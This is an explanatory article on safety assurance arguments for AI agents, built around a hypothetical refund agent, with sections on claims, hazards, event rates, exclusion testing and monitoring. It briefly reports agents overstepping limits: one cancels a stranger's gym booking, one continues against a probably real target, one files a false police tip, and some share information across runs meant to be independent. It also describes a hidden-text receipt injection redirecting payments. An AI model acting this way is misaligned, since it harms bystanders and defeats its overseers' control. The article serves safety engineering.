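# Safety assurance arguments for autonomous AI agents

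## What a safety argument for an AI agent is

A safety argument for an AI agent is a chain of reasoning from evidence, such as test results or facts about how engineers built the system, to the claim that the agent is acceptably safe in stated conditions. Engineers in nuclear power, rail and defence have written such arguments for decades. Since 2024, AI companies, academics and government institutes have been trying to apply the practice to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems.

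An *agent* is an AI system that receives a goal and chooses and carries out a sequence of actions with little human direction. Its core is a model, usually a large language model, which on its own only produces text. Ordinary software around the model, the *scaffold*, gives it tools, memory and permissions and carries out the actions it proposes. For example, an online shop might put an agent in charge of refunds. When a customer writes in, the model reads the message, has the scaffold look up the order, compares the case with the shop's refund policy, and either calls a payment tool or refuses. No employee sees the case unless the agent passes it on. Before switching the agent on, the shop wants to know how often the agent will pay refunds that the shop does not owe.

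### Why an agent is harder to argue about than a chatbot

A person decides what to do with a chatbot's answer. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio remarked in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *When Autonomous AI Tests the Limits of Oversight* that with chatbots "the human is in the loop", whereas an agent can work on a problem for hours or days. The developer of an agent therefore has to account for mistakes that a chatbot's user might have caught.

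Some of the difficulty is that the chance of failure grows with the number of steps. If each step goes wrong with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n steps goes wrong is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 1 in 1,000, a refund request that takes ten steps fails about 1% of the time, and a task of 200 steps fails 18% of the time. These figures are only a rough guide because real steps are not independent. An agent that misreads an order at step two will probably build on the mistake, though it may also notice it at step five. Still, a good score on single answers is weak evidence about long runs. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how a model built for long tasks failed during limited internal use in ways that the company's tests had missed, which led the company to pause access. In some scenarios, each step could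 look acceptable even though nobody would have approved the result of the whole sequence.

An agent may also be unable to undo the effects of its actions. In *AI Safety*, Lu and Bengio (2026) describe an Australian who asked a personal agent whether it could move him up from fourth place on the waitlist for a gym class. The agent found that the booking system did not check whose reservation it was cancelling, and tested the weakness by removing the first person on the waitlist. A chatbot with the same poor judgement could at worst have suggested doing this. The user, now third, immediately told the agent to reverse the cancellation, but it could not.

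An agent's surroundings are also open-ended, so testers cannot list everything it will meet. The refund agent must handle whatever customers write, and some customers will have read online which stories get refunds. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024), a report that supplied much of the vocabulary for later work on AI, distinguishes two problems. "Distribution shift" means that conditions in use differ from those in testing, for instance because users collectively put more effort into tricking the system than the testers did. "Black swans" are inputs that trigger very bad behaviour and are rare enough to be missed in testing but common enough to turn up in use.

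### Claim, argument, evidence, assumption

Rushby (2015), in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, identifies three elements of a safety argument: a claim that the system has a given property, evidence about the system, and an argument that this evidence is enough to establish the claim. A folder of test reports contains evidence but no such argument. An assumption is a statement that the argument relies on without supporting it. The *safety case* is the maintained document that sets out the claim, evidence, argument and assumptions. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, add the rule that a system counts as unsafe until someone has made a convincing argument that it is safe.

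Safety cases can run to hundreds of pages, and readers may struggle to find the argument in ordinary prose. In the early 1990s, researchers at the University of York therefore devised *goal structuring notation* (GSN), which presents an argument as a diagram. The Safety-Critical Systems Club, a British engineering body, defines the notation in its *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021). A rectangle holds a claim, called a goal. A parallelogram holds a strategy, the reasoning by which lower goals together support the one above. A circle, called a solution, refers to a piece of evidence. An oval marked "A" holds an assumption, and a context box gives the conditions in which the claim applies. Arrows with solid heads lead from a claim to its support, and arrows with hollow heads lead to its context and assumptions.

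For the refund agent a small tree might look like this, with indentation in place of arrows:

- **G1 (goal):** The agent pays a refund that the shop does not owe in at most 1 of 10,000 requests.
  - **C1 (context):** The shop's refund desk, with written requests, read-only order records and one payment tool.
  - **S1 (strategy):** Argue separately about refunds that match no recorded purchase and refunds that match a purchase but break the refund policy.
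    - **A1 (assumption):** The payment tool is the agent's only way of moving money.
    - **G2 (goal):** The payment tool rejects every refund that matches no recorded purchase.
      - **Sn1 (solution):** Code review and test report for the payment tool.
    - **G3 (goal):** The agent pays a refund that matches a purchase but breaks the policy in at most 1 of 10,000 requests.
      - **A2 (assumption):** Customers after launch write requests like those in the trial.
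      - **Sn2 (solution):** Record of 30,000 trial requests without one such refund.

The drawing lets a critic point to the weak spot. If the agent can also hand out vouchers, A1 is false and the split in S1 no longer covers everything. A2 fails once a customer posts a successful sob story on a forum. A critic may also object to the links. GSN permits a goal to rest directly on evidence, as G2 and G3 do, but the reader must then work out why the evidence is enough. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) criticizes a published AI safety argument for putting evidence directly under the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattack, with no reasoning in between.

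Even a flawless tree would not be a guarantee. If the agent's true error rate were exactly 1 in 10,000, the clean run of 30,000 trial requests in Sn2 would still happen by luck about one time in twenty. Rushby calls such arguments inductive, meaning that the premises strongly support the conclusion but do not prove it. In a deductive argument, anyone who accepts the premises has to accept the conclusion. G2 might get a deductive argument, since engineers can sometimes prove mathematically that a short program never does a certain thing. But a proof about a real system is only as good as its assumptions, and those rest on evidence. A1, for example, is a statement about the shop's computers, so somebody has to check them. Rushby also notes that there is no agreed method for measuring how strong an inductive argument is, so evaluating a safety case still depends largely on judgement.

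### From reactors to frontier AI

Safety cases originated in Britain, largely in response to accidents. *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?* (Sujan, Habli and colleagues, 2016) traces their history through six industries. A fire at the Windscale reactor in 1957 led to the Nuclear Installations Act of 1959, revised in 1965, which introduced licences and, with them, safety cases. The offshore oil industry adopted them after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. The railways followed in 1994, during privatisation, and the Ministry of Defence added them to its procurement standard in 1996. According to Wilkinson's *Safety Cases* (2002), the operator, who creates the risk and knows the installation best, writes the case, and a competent, independent regulator with the power to stop the activity challenges it.

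Aviation, which AI writers often cite, is a mixed example. It uses safety cases on the ground side, but aircraft certification does not require them, and airliners still have an extremely low accident rate. Sujan and colleagues found no empirical evidence that regulation through safety cases works better than regulation without them; industries adopted them because writing the reasoning down seemed plainly better than leaving it implicit. Rushby does report that reportable accidents in the British offshore industry fell by more than 75% within a decade of the reform, but other things also changed in those years. There is therefore little measured evidence that the method AI developers have borrowed is effective, despite its long use.

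The borrowing began in earnest in 2024. Clymer and colleagues published their framework in March. In August the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) announced a research programme on safety cases. It noted that Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both included safety cases in their plans for more capable models. It also acknowledged that nobody could yet write a full case for systems much more advanced than those that existed then. Buhl and colleagues followed in October. In November AISI published a template, which it described as a proof of concept, for arguing that a current model lacks a dangerous capability.

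In the older safety engineering tradition, which Feakins and colleagues come from, a safety case begins with the first design decisions and ends when the system goes out of service. They argue that much of the AI work instead produces a justification at the end of development, that the system is safe to release because the developer tested it and found nothing wrong. Aerospace engineers would not accept this, because they consider an aircraft safe on the basis of decisions they took throughout its development, and testing is one step among many. The objection is fair, and it applies most to arguments that consist only of tests.

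*Accountable partial understanding* (2026) points out another difficulty in applying conventional safety cases to agents. Such cases presuppose a fairly stable system, fairly stable evidence and changes that people manage. An agent's prompts, tools and underlying model may all change, AI tools may select or summarise the evidence, and all of this can happen faster than people can revise the safety case by hand. A worked case for a coding agent in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) shows how far the practice has come. The case is detailed, with "defeaters" (considerations that would undo a claim) written next to the claims. But it argues only that, once the specified controls are in place and the evidence has come in, someone could make the case that the agent is safe to deploy.

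### The model and the system around it

In the refund tree, G2 holds whichever model the shop installs, because it concerns the payment tool. G3 depends on the model, so the shop has to argue it again with every upgrade. Claiming that a model is safe is different from claiming that the system containing it is safe, and the claim about the system matters to the people affected. Clymer and colleagues therefore make the "macrosystem" the subject of a safety case, which consists of the models, the other software, and the people who review flagged outputs.

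Lu and Bengio sort failures in the same way, and the gym booking shows why one level is not enough. The model pursued its user's goal in a way it should have rejected, and the booking system accepted a cancellation without checking who owned the reservation. If either had worked properly, the stranger would have kept their place. Lu and Bengio also discuss incidents that Anthropic disclosed in 2026, in which a configuration error left test machines connected to the internet although the agents' instructions described a closed simulation. Under this same fault, one older model carried on after recognising that its target was probably real, while a newer one stopped when it reached the same conclusion. A safety argument based only on the machines' isolation would have relied on a false assumption, and one based only on the model's good behaviour would have held for some models but not others.

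What counts as "the system" depends on the boundary one chooses. Lu and Bengio note that an agent with its own safeguards can become a component of a larger system, which then needs its own safety argument.

### Four ways of supporting the claim

*Exclusion* means that the shop tests candidate models and refuses to deploy any that it cannot show to be safe enough. The 30,000 trial requests in Sn2 are evidence for this decision.

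A *design-based argument* concerns what the system can do, whatever the model proposes. Such an argument could be based on the payment tool that rejects refunds without a purchase, or on a tool that cannot pay more than the purchase price.

A *formal bound* is a mathematically derived upper limit on the probability of the undesirable event. The limit is valid if its assumptions hold, so much of the work is finding assumptions that are true of a real agent and still strong enough to give a useful limit.

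*Run-time monitoring* leaves the decision about whether to allow an action until the agent is working. A *run-time monitor* is a program or a second model that checks the agent's actions and can block, pause or report them. If the refund agent proposes a wrong refund in 1 of 1,000 requests and the monitor stops nine out of ten of those, the shop's rate of wrong refunds is back to 1 in 10,000.

A real argument will usually combine several of these, as the small tree already does.

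Clymer and colleagues divided safety arguments differently, into inability, control, trustworthiness and deference. An inability argument is that the AI system could not cause the harm in any realistic setting, even without restrictions. A control argument is that measures around the system prevent the harm, and this category includes both design and run-time monitoring. A trustworthiness argument is that the system could do harm but reliably behaves as intended. In a deference argument, people rely on what they are told by AI advisors that have proved at least as credible as human experts. Clymer and colleagues were concerned with catastrophes, and expected developers to move through the four types in this order as AI systems grew more powerful.

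Clymer and colleagues' categories are reasons why the harm does not happen, whereas exclusion, design, bounds and monitoring are ways of establishing that it does not, so the two lists do not match one to one. Exclusion can support a claim of inability or one of trustworthiness, depending on what the tests measure. Of these two, only trustworthiness is much use for the refund agent, because an agent that can pay refunds can pay a wrong one. A formal bound could in principle support several of the categories, though Clymer and colleagues list formal certification under trustworthiness. None of the four methods really corresponds to deference, except perhaps monitoring when the monitor is an AI model whose verdicts people accept without checking.

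## Stating the claim: which system, which events, how often

G1, the claim at the top of the refund tree, doesn't specify whether a voucher counts as a refund, whether "the agent" includes the service that checks customers' identity, or who decides afterwards that the shop did not owe the money. Two people could accept G1 and later disagree about whether it had turned out true.

Engineers draw a boundary around the system, describe the conditions in which it will work, list the hazards, define the events they want to limit, and choose a unit and a rate, roughly in that order. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026), from the University of York, sets out a detailed method for autonomous systems, with eight stages and 31 activities. Hawkins and colleagues expect developers to repeat the stages several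 times, because a design decision can reveal a hazard that the first list missed. Their examples are robots and vehicles, so the method needs some adapting for software agents.

The shop also has a more serious worry than G1, which is that the agent could send a customer's money or personal data to a stranger. That would harm the customer, whereas a refund the shop does not owe costs only the shop. The shop expects the agent to handle 1,000,000 tasks a year, where a task is one request from first message to last. It decides to tolerate 10 cases a year, or 1 in 100,000 tasks, in which money or personal data goes to someone whose identity it has not verified.

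### The system boundary

*Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* (Long, 2026) describes the system's boundary as a border on a large causal diagram. The parts the designer is responsible for, usually those they control, go inside the border, and the environment goes outside. Drawing the border too tightly leaves some risks out of the argument, while drawing it too widely makes the designer answer for risks they can do nothing about.

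The shop draws the system boundary around the model, the scaffold, the payment and email tools, and the employees who take over difficult cases, leaving customers and the bank outside. The identity service is harder to place because the shop's mobile app uses it too. Suppose the app team makes one-time codes valid for a day instead of ten minutes. The refund agent has not changed and would pass all its old tests, but a stranger who finds yesterday's code can now use it. An argument that leaves the shared service outside the boundary will not cover this change. If the service is inside, the app team has to consult the refund team before changing it.

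The system named in the claim cannot include the company that supplies the model, because the shop has no power over that company. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing Safety Cases for AI Systems*, point out that suppliers may update a model without notice, whereas aircraft software stays frozen after certification. If the supplier offers fixed versions, the shop can record the model version as an assumption and set the scaffold to run only with that version.

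An agent can also fail because of what another agent does. Suppose the shop also has a delivery agent that can change the contact details on an account. A thief persuades it to enter a new email address, then asks the refund agent for money. The refund agent sends its code to the new address, receives the right answer and pays. Testing the refund agent alone would not reveal this problem. Clymer and colleagues therefore have developers assess each subsystem alone first, then look for ways interactions between subsystems could cause an unacceptable outcome. Hawkins and colleagues consider how a system interacts with other agents, but they explicitly exclude the additional problems of several autonomous systems working together, so a developer with many cooperating agents will need more than their method.

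### Operating conditions

Hawkins and colleagues start with what the system will do on its own, which is often only part of its job. An office robot might deliver packages but rely on a person to load them. If a person has to watch the system and intervene, the developer should write down who is responsible for what. The refund agent may look up orders, run the identity check, answer questions about an order and pay refunds. It normally refunds the original card, but it may pay into another account if that card has expired. An employee handles large refunds.

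Next they describe the surroundings in what they call an operational domain model (for self-driving cars, the usual term is operational design domain). Much of the difficulty is choosing the level of detail. A model for an office robot that contains only "walls" omits that some sensors cannot detect translucent ones. The model for a shuttle bus should list children and adults separately. For the refund agent, "customers" is too coarse, since it covers people writing on behalf of an elderly parent, people who have lost their phone and people pretending to be someone else. But each added feature multiplies the number of combinations. Ten features with three values each already give 59,049, more than anyone will analyse one by one.

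A list of features also leaves out the order of events. Hawkins and colleagues distinguish a *scene*, a snapshot, from a *scenario*, in which actions and events lead from one scene to the next. For example, a customer passes the identity check on Monday and forwards the email thread to a friend, who replies on Tuesday with a question about the order. Each message looks ordinary by itself. The guidance concedes that nobody can list every scenario in an environment as open as a city street, so the aim is to leave as few unlisted as possible. Developers can simulate the scenarios, compare the list with records from systems in use and ask experienced people to review it. The shop could compare its list with every request its employees handled last year, but that record will lack tricks people invent only once they know they are writing to a machine.

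Because conditions will sometimes fall outside the described operating context, Hawkins and colleagues require one claim that the system is safe enough inside that context and another that it remains so outside. The developer has to show that the system recognises the edge of its operating context and has a strategy for minimising risk beyond it. This is easier for the refund agent than for a car on a motorway. If a request arrives in a language the shop has not tested, the agent can pass it to an employee before sending anything.

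In *Quick Look At Redefining Safety*, a set of slides on autonomous systems, the engineer Koopman (2025) asks who or what handles such departures and who or what prevents deliberate abuse. Long notes that safety arguments usually concern intended use and set adversarial use aside. For the refund agent, that convention would leave out most of the danger, because many of the people who fail an identity check and still want money are lying. A claim restricted to honest customers might be true, but the shop would learn little from it. If the shop left the restriction unstated, readers would assume that the claim covered fraud. The shop therefore includes impostors among its users.

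### Hazards and undesirable events

A hazard is a situation that could lead to harm. Hawkins and colleagues write each hazardous scenario in a set form: an operating scenario, the relevant state of the environment, and a decision by the system. For the refund agent some entries might be:

| Operating scenario | State of the environment | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| A customer asks for a copy of their order history | Someone changed the email address on the account an hour ago | The agent sends the history to the new address |
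| A friend replies to a forwarded thread | The agent's memory still marks the thread as verified | The agent answers the friend's question about the order |
| A customer attaches a receipt | The file contains hidden text naming another bank account | The agent pays into that account |
| A customer asks for a refund | The identity service is down and returns a blank result | The agent treats the blank as a pass |

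The form is useful because a decision is rarely hazardous on its own. For example, the agent should normally send the order history to the address on file.

Engineers also have older techniques for finding hazards. In failure mode and effects analysis, they ask how each component could fail. In fault tree analysis, they start from the unwanted event and work back to the combinations of failures that would produce it. Both work well when people understand how the components behave. Lee and colleagues object that developers discover a large model's capabilities after training rather than specifying them beforehand. A fault tree for the refund agent would still be informative about the tools and the identity service, but it would be incomplete for the model because nobody can fully list the ways the model could fail.

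The shop uses the hazards to define an event it can count. *What Do We Actually Mean by AI Safety?*, an essay on assurance, describes a hypothetical charity that instructs its agent not to disclose confidential donor information. To check the agent's emails against this instruction, an auditor would first have to decide which information is confidential, and from whom. "The agent must not harm customers" would be even harder to apply.

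Under the shop's definition, an event occurs when the payment tool transfers money, or any tool sends a customer's name, address, order history or payment details out of the shop's systems, to a recipient who has not passed the identity check for that customer's account. To pass, the recipient must have entered a one-time code in the same conversation within the last 30 minutes, and the shop must have sent that code to contact details that were at least a week old. All four rows of the table now lead to events. A payment that the agent proposes but the payment tool blocks is not an event, because no money has left the shop.

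Because the definition refers only to things that computers record, a program can check all 1,000,000 tasks by comparing every payment and message with the identity log. (A mathematical proof would also require translating the definition into logic.) If an employee had to judge each case instead and could read 10,000 a year, they would come across an event about once in ten years with an agent exactly at the limit.

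This precise definition counts something slightly different from what the shop cares about. A thief with the customer's stolen phone can enter the code and so counts as verified. Telling a husband when his wife's parcel will arrive counts as an event. The shop can accept the second problem, but it should list the stolen phone as a separate hazard with its own limit, so that readers don't think the limit of 10 covers it.

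### The unit and the limit

The shop could state the same limit per year, per task or per action. At 1,000,000 tasks a year, the following are roughly equivalent:

| Unit | Limit |
|---|---|
| Per year | 10 |
| Per task | 1 in 100,000 |
| Per payment or message, at two per task | 1 in 200,000 |
| Per step, at 10 steps per task | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Per step, at 50 steps per task | 1 in 5,000,000 |

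A limit that looks strict per step can be lax per year. A developer might report that the agent goes wrong in only 1 of 10,000 steps. If errors are independent and each one causes an event, a 50-step task has about a 0.5% chance of at least one event. If every task were that long, the shop would have about 5,000 events a year, 500 times its limit.

The shop sets its limit per task because testers also run whole tasks. It still has to state the volume of tasks. If business doubles, a limit per task allows 20 events a year, while a limit of 10 events a year becomes a stricter 1 in 200,000 tasks. Counting by task also leaves out the size of an event. One email sent to 3,000 wrong addresses counts as a single bad task, so the shop might want a second, much lower limit for mass disclosures.

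"Ten a year" could mean an average or a ceiling, and here it means an average. If the agent's true rate is exactly 1 in 100,000 and events are independent, more than 10 will occur by chance in about 42% of years. To stay at or below 10 in 95% of years, the shop would need an average of about six.

Impostors make any average less stable. If 1 in 1,000 requests comes from an impostor, the agent meets 1,000 a year and has to stop 99% of them to stay within 10 events a year. If impostors increase to 1 in 100 requests, it has to stop 99.9%. Impostors also learn from one another, and a trick that works 200 times over a weekend, before anyone notices, uses up twenty years of the allowance. The claim therefore depends on assumptions about how common impostors are and how quickly the shop reacts to a new trick.

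Hawkins and colleagues assume that an acceptable definition of "sufficiently safe" already exists, and do not say how to choose the number. Such a definition is hard to find, they explain, because people may tolerate a different level of risk from an autonomous system than from an equivalent non-autonomous one, developers have to trade off new risks against benefits, and there are also ethical questions. The shop might start with its own employees' record. But Lee and colleagues warn that the human or automated systems used as baselines were often never formally certified, so "no worse than before" may mean no worse than something nobody has examined. Staying below the level at which a regulator would step in is not enough either. Koopman criticises the car industry for defining safety as the absence of unreasonable risk, because this means only that a car is not dangerous enough to be recalled.

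The shop settles on 10 because it can investigate that many cases individually and compensate the customers. It must also be able to show that it meets the limit. If testing were the only evidence, supporting a rate of 1 in 100,000 with 95% confidence would take about 300,000 test tasks without an event, which is expensive but conceivable. A limit of one in a billion would take 3 billion such tasks, or 3,000 years of the shop's traffic, and no amount of testing can show that an event will never happen. A developer who claims either of these stricter limits needs another kind of argument.

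People can also claim too much from test results. *What Do We Actually Mean by AI Safety?* lists four conclusions someone might draw from 10,000 tests without a leak: that no leak occurred in those tests, that the model passed the test suite, that the system will not leak in use, and that it cannot leak. Each requires stronger evidence than the one before. For the refund agent, 10,000 clean tests would be weak evidence even for the modest claim of at most 1 failure in 100,000, because an agent with ten times that rate would still have a 37% chance of passing them all.

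### When the agent is highly capable

The refund agent has one job and a few tools. Long, a doctoral student in York's own safety assurance community, argues that for advanced AI systems it is unclear how to use these engineering methods, or whether they work, because anyone who tries immediately runs into unsolved scientific problems. Long identifies these as problems of *agent foundations*, a field that seeks precise accounts of what an agent is, what it means for an agent to have goals, and where the agent ends and its environment begins.

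A safety argument depends on where the boundary between the agent and its environment is drawn. In classical theory, the agent is separate from its environment and exchanges only observations and actions with it. *Embedded Agency as a Lens on LLM Systems* examines language models as agents that are part of the environment they reason about. An agent with access to a computer's command line might rewrite its own scaffold, start copies of itself or leave notes for later runs, and any of these would change the boundary its engineers had drawn. After OpenAI's agents pooled discoveries in 2026 across runs that were meant to be independent, Autio (2026), in *Agent-Boundary Uncertainty*, asked whether "the agent" had been the model's weights, one running instance, an instance with its memory and tools, or the whole cluster. Engineers would have something different to fix in each case. A safety argument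 about single instances would not have covered the channel between them.

Intended use is also hard to specify. An assistant that will do anything its owner asks on a computer has too many scenarios to list, and listing prohibitions instead works poorly. Brinsa (2026), in *Safe, as They See It*, describes an agent that was forbidden to log in or make purchases but sent the police a false tip because no rule mentioned forms. The shop could pick two kinds of harm and define them using its logs. But if an agent ran a company's research for six months, reasonable people might disagree about whether a given result was harmful at all, so harms could not be counted.

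Safety engineers can reply that they do not need a theory of agency. *On the Meaning of AI Safety* (2025) treats safety as a property of the whole system, which depends on its technological, physical and social context. Feakins and colleagues and Buhl and colleagues likewise tie a safety case to a given context of use. The refund claim, for example, can be checked without knowing the model's goals or whether two instances of it are one agent or two, because the claim is about what leaves the shop through known tools. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025) also calls for equally systematic treatment when a general-purpose model powers the system, with particular attention to novel hazardous behaviours and open contexts. But requiring a safety case to cover open contexts does not by itself provide a way to list what happens in them.

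The engineers' reply works for the refund agent as long as the agent can send things only through those tools. With a weak model, ordinary security checks can support that assumption. With a model that is good at finding flaws in software, whether the assumption holds depends partly on what the model is able and inclined to do, which brings back some of the general questions that Long raises. The objection is therefore much stronger against "this model is safe" than against a narrow claim about a narrow use, though it still has some force against the narrow claim. The narrow claim also doesn't carry over when the agent is given new tools. If the shop later gives it a web browser to look up delivery problems, personal data could leave in many new ways. The shop would have to redraw the boundary and redo the list of hazards, and it might no longer be able to finish the list.

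## Excluding unsafe models by testing

The shop needs an agent that stays within its limit of 10 events a year. Suppose it has ten candidates, made by combining models from several suppliers with different instructions. *Exclusion* is a rule for deciding among them. Before testing, the shop fixes a threshold, here 1 event in 100,000 tasks, and a level of confidence, here 95%. It then runs candidates on test tasks while a program counts the events. It may deploy a candidate only if the results show, at that confidence, that the candidate meets the threshold. It rejects all the others, including those whose results are inconclusive.

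In ordinary testing, the developer often releases a model unless someone finds a problem. A model that gets through 100 tasks without an event passes under that rule but fails under exclusion, because 100 tasks are far too few to show that the event rate is as low as 1 in 100,000. A developer who follows the exclusion rule therefore can't improve a model's chances of passing by testing it less.

The shop must also be able to manage without an agent, with employees continuing to handle refunds if every candidate fails. A company that has already laid off its refund staff will find it much harder to avoid lowering the threshold.

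### Seldonian algorithms

Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2017), in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, built this rule into machine learning itself. A later version, *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, appeared in *Science* in 2019. An ordinary learning algorithm searches for the solution θ (a prediction formula, say, or a treatment plan) that scores highest on some objective. A user who wants to prevent a certain behaviour has to add a penalty to the objective and guess how heavy it should be. A *Seldonian* algorithm, which the researchers named after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*, takes the unwanted behaviour as a separate input. The user supplies a measure g, which is above zero when a solution behaves unacceptably, and a tolerated probability δ. The designer has to ensure that the algorithm a, applied to randomly drawn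 data D, satisfies

Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ.

In words, the algorithm returns an unacceptable solution at most a share δ of the time. For the refund agent, g would be a candidate's event rate minus 1 in 100,000, and δ would be 5%. The shop could then proceed as follows:

1. It divides its test tasks into two sets, say 50,000 for choosing and 300,000 for checking.
2. In *candidate selection*, it runs each of the ten candidates on 5,000 tasks from the first set. Among those that look likely to pass the check, it picks the one that completes the most requests correctly.
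3. In the *safety test*, it runs this one candidate on the second set and calculates an upper limit on g that holds with 95% confidence.
4. If the upper limit is zero or less, it deploys the candidate. Otherwise the output is "No Solution Found".

The second set has to be fresh because the winner of the selection step probably owes part of its score to luck.

In one experiment, Thomas and colleagues used data from 43,303 students to predict university grades from nine entrance exam scores. Three standard methods overestimated men's grades and underestimated women's. The Seldonian versions kept the average errors for the two groups within 0.05 grade points of each other, with about 95% probability. In another experiment, the algorithms adjusted insulin doses before meals in a simulator of type 1 diabetes. The standard algorithm often proposed changes that made dangerously low blood sugar more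 common, even though its objective penalised such episodes. The Seldonian algorithm never did this in 200 trials, and it found safe improvements with three to six months of data.

The guarantee applies to the procedure over many uses, and "No Solution Found" counts as an acceptable output. If 1,000 shops follow the procedure and every candidate they can buy is slightly over the limit, about 50 shops will find that their candidate passes and will deploy an unsafe agent. The procedure still meets its guarantee, because it went wrong only 5% of the time.

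Rare events also cause statistical problems. Thomas and colleagues calculated their upper limits with standard tools such as Student's t-test and Hoeffding's inequality. If a sample contains no events, its variance is zero, and a t-test would absurdly put the upper limit at zero too. Hoeffding's inequality remains valid, but the shop would need about 15 billion clean tasks to support its limit that way. An exact calculation for yes-or-no outcomes requires far fewer.

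### What a clean record shows

If a candidate causes an event with probability p on each task, independently of the other tasks, the chance of no events in n tasks is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−np) for small p. If testing produces no events, the 95% upper limit on p is the value at which this chance is 5%. Since e^(−3) is about 0.05, the limit is about 3/n.

| Tasks without an event | 95% upper limit on the rate | Events a year still possible at that limit |
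|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 300 |
| 100,000 | 3 in 100,000 | 30 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 10 |

After 10,000 tasks without an event, then, the shop cannot rule out 300 events a year, which is thirty times its limit. The true figure may be much lower, but under exclusion the shop has to base its decision on what it can show.

This strict rule will reject some good agents. An agent with a true rate of 1 in 1,000,000, ten times better than required, still has a 26% chance of causing at least one event in 300,000 tasks. A longer test can allow a few events. With one event the upper limit is about 4.7/n, and with two it is about 6.3/n. If the shop runs 630,000 tasks and accepts up to two events, it has the same confidence about its limit and wrongly rejects the good agent only about 3% of the time. The shop has to choose this plan before it starts,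 because extending the test whenever the results are disappointing gives a bad agent extra chances to pass.

The 3/n rule assumes that the tests are independent, which is harder to achieve than it sounds. Testers might write 500 scenarios and have a language model produce 600 variants of each, with new names and amounts. If the agent handles all variants of a scenario the same way, the shop has run only 500 independent tests, and the limit is 3 in 500, or 6,000 events a year.

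### Why very low rates are out of reach

Aircraft engineers faced this problem long before AI developers. For flight-critical functions, they aim for no more than about one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. NASA researchers Butler and Finelli (1993) argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that testing cannot establish such a low failure rate for software. By the 3/n rule, the test would have to run for 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Running a thousand copies in parallel would still take about 340 years.

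Butler and Finelli also rejected some apparent shortcuts, such as extrapolating from the growing intervals between failures as programmers fix faults. Another was to combine several versions of a program written by different teams and multiply their failure rates. Suppose the shop uses two models that each approve a wrong payment in 1 of 1,000 tasks, and pays only when both approve. The combined rate would be 1 in 1,000,000 only if the models erred independently, and models that learned from similar data may well approve the same wrong payments. To confirm a rate of 1 in 1,000,000 by testing, the shop would need 3 million clean tasks, as many as for a single model with that rate.

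Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* by examining how well a clean record predicts future performance. Someone who starts with no opinion about the failure rate, treating every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely, should conclude after n successful tasks that the next m will also succeed with probability (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). When m equals n, this is about a half. After 300,000 clean tests, the shop has an even chance of handling the next 300,000 requests without an event, and a 23% chance of a clean year. Anyone who wants more confidence needs a reason beyond the test record. Littlewood and Strigini considered other evidence, such as careful development methods and the record of similar products, and judged that it could not provide the extra confidence needed at the failure rates aviation requires.

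Developers can copy a software agent more easily than an aircraft computer, so a wealthy company could perhaps run 3 billion tasks. It would have more trouble finding 3 billion realistic tasks that differ in ways that matter.

The refund agent's limit is much less strict, and the shop might need even fewer tests if it knows where events come from. If only impostors could cause events, and 1,000 of them wrote in each year, the agent would have to stop 99% of them, which the shop could show with 300 clean tests against realistic impostors. But honest customers can cause events too, for instance by forwarding a verified thread to a friend. If the shop allows five events a year from each group, it needs about 600 clean tests with impostors and 600,000 with honest customers. Separating the groups therefore saves work only if the shop can show in some other way that honest requests are safe.

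### Testing many candidates

These figures all apply to one test of one model. Suppose a less demanding shop requires 1,000 tasks without a failure. A model that fails 1 task in 1,000 has a 37% chance of passing. If the shop tests ten such models and their results are independent, the chance that all ten fail the test is 0.63¹⁰, or about 1%, so there is about a 99% chance that at least one passes. The shop then deploys a model with a spotless test record that, at 1,000,000 tasks a year, fails about 1,000 times a year.

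After a failed test, developers often rewrite the instructions and run the test again, or wait for the supplier's next version. If the changes make no real difference, the arithmetic is the same as for testing several bad models. Reusing the test tasks is worse, because the developer may fix only the failures that the test revealed and leave similar ones in place.

The shop can correct for this with less than twice as much testing per candidate. To keep the chance of passing any of ten unsafe candidates at 5%, it can allow each of them a chance of 0.5%. The upper limit then becomes about 5.3/n, so each candidate needs 530,000 clean tasks instead of 300,000. The Seldonian procedure needs even less testing, because only one candidate reaches the safety test. Its guarantee no longer holds if that candidate fails and the shop tries the runner-up on the same 300,000 tasks. Either way, the shop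 has to count every attempt, including versions it abandoned months ago. A safety case that reports only the successful test leaves out the number of attempts, which readers need to interpret the result. The share of passing models that are unsafe also depends on how often training produces an unsafe one, which no test of a single model can show.

### Inability arguments

The shop measures how often things go wrong in its refund agent's ordinary work. Developers worried about a catastrophe more often test what a model can do at its best and exclude it if it is too capable. The result is an inability argument, which Buhl and colleagues break down into a series of capability "red lines" that the system must not cross.

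*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024), the template that AISI published in November 2024, applies this approach to cyberattacks. It starts with the claim that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk and works down to the test scores that support it.

Testing begins with *risk models*, each combining an attacker, a method and a target. In the main example, someone with technical skills but no security expertise uses the AI system to find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure. Developers concentrate on the easiest risk models, reasoning that a system that cannot help with those will not help with harder ones.

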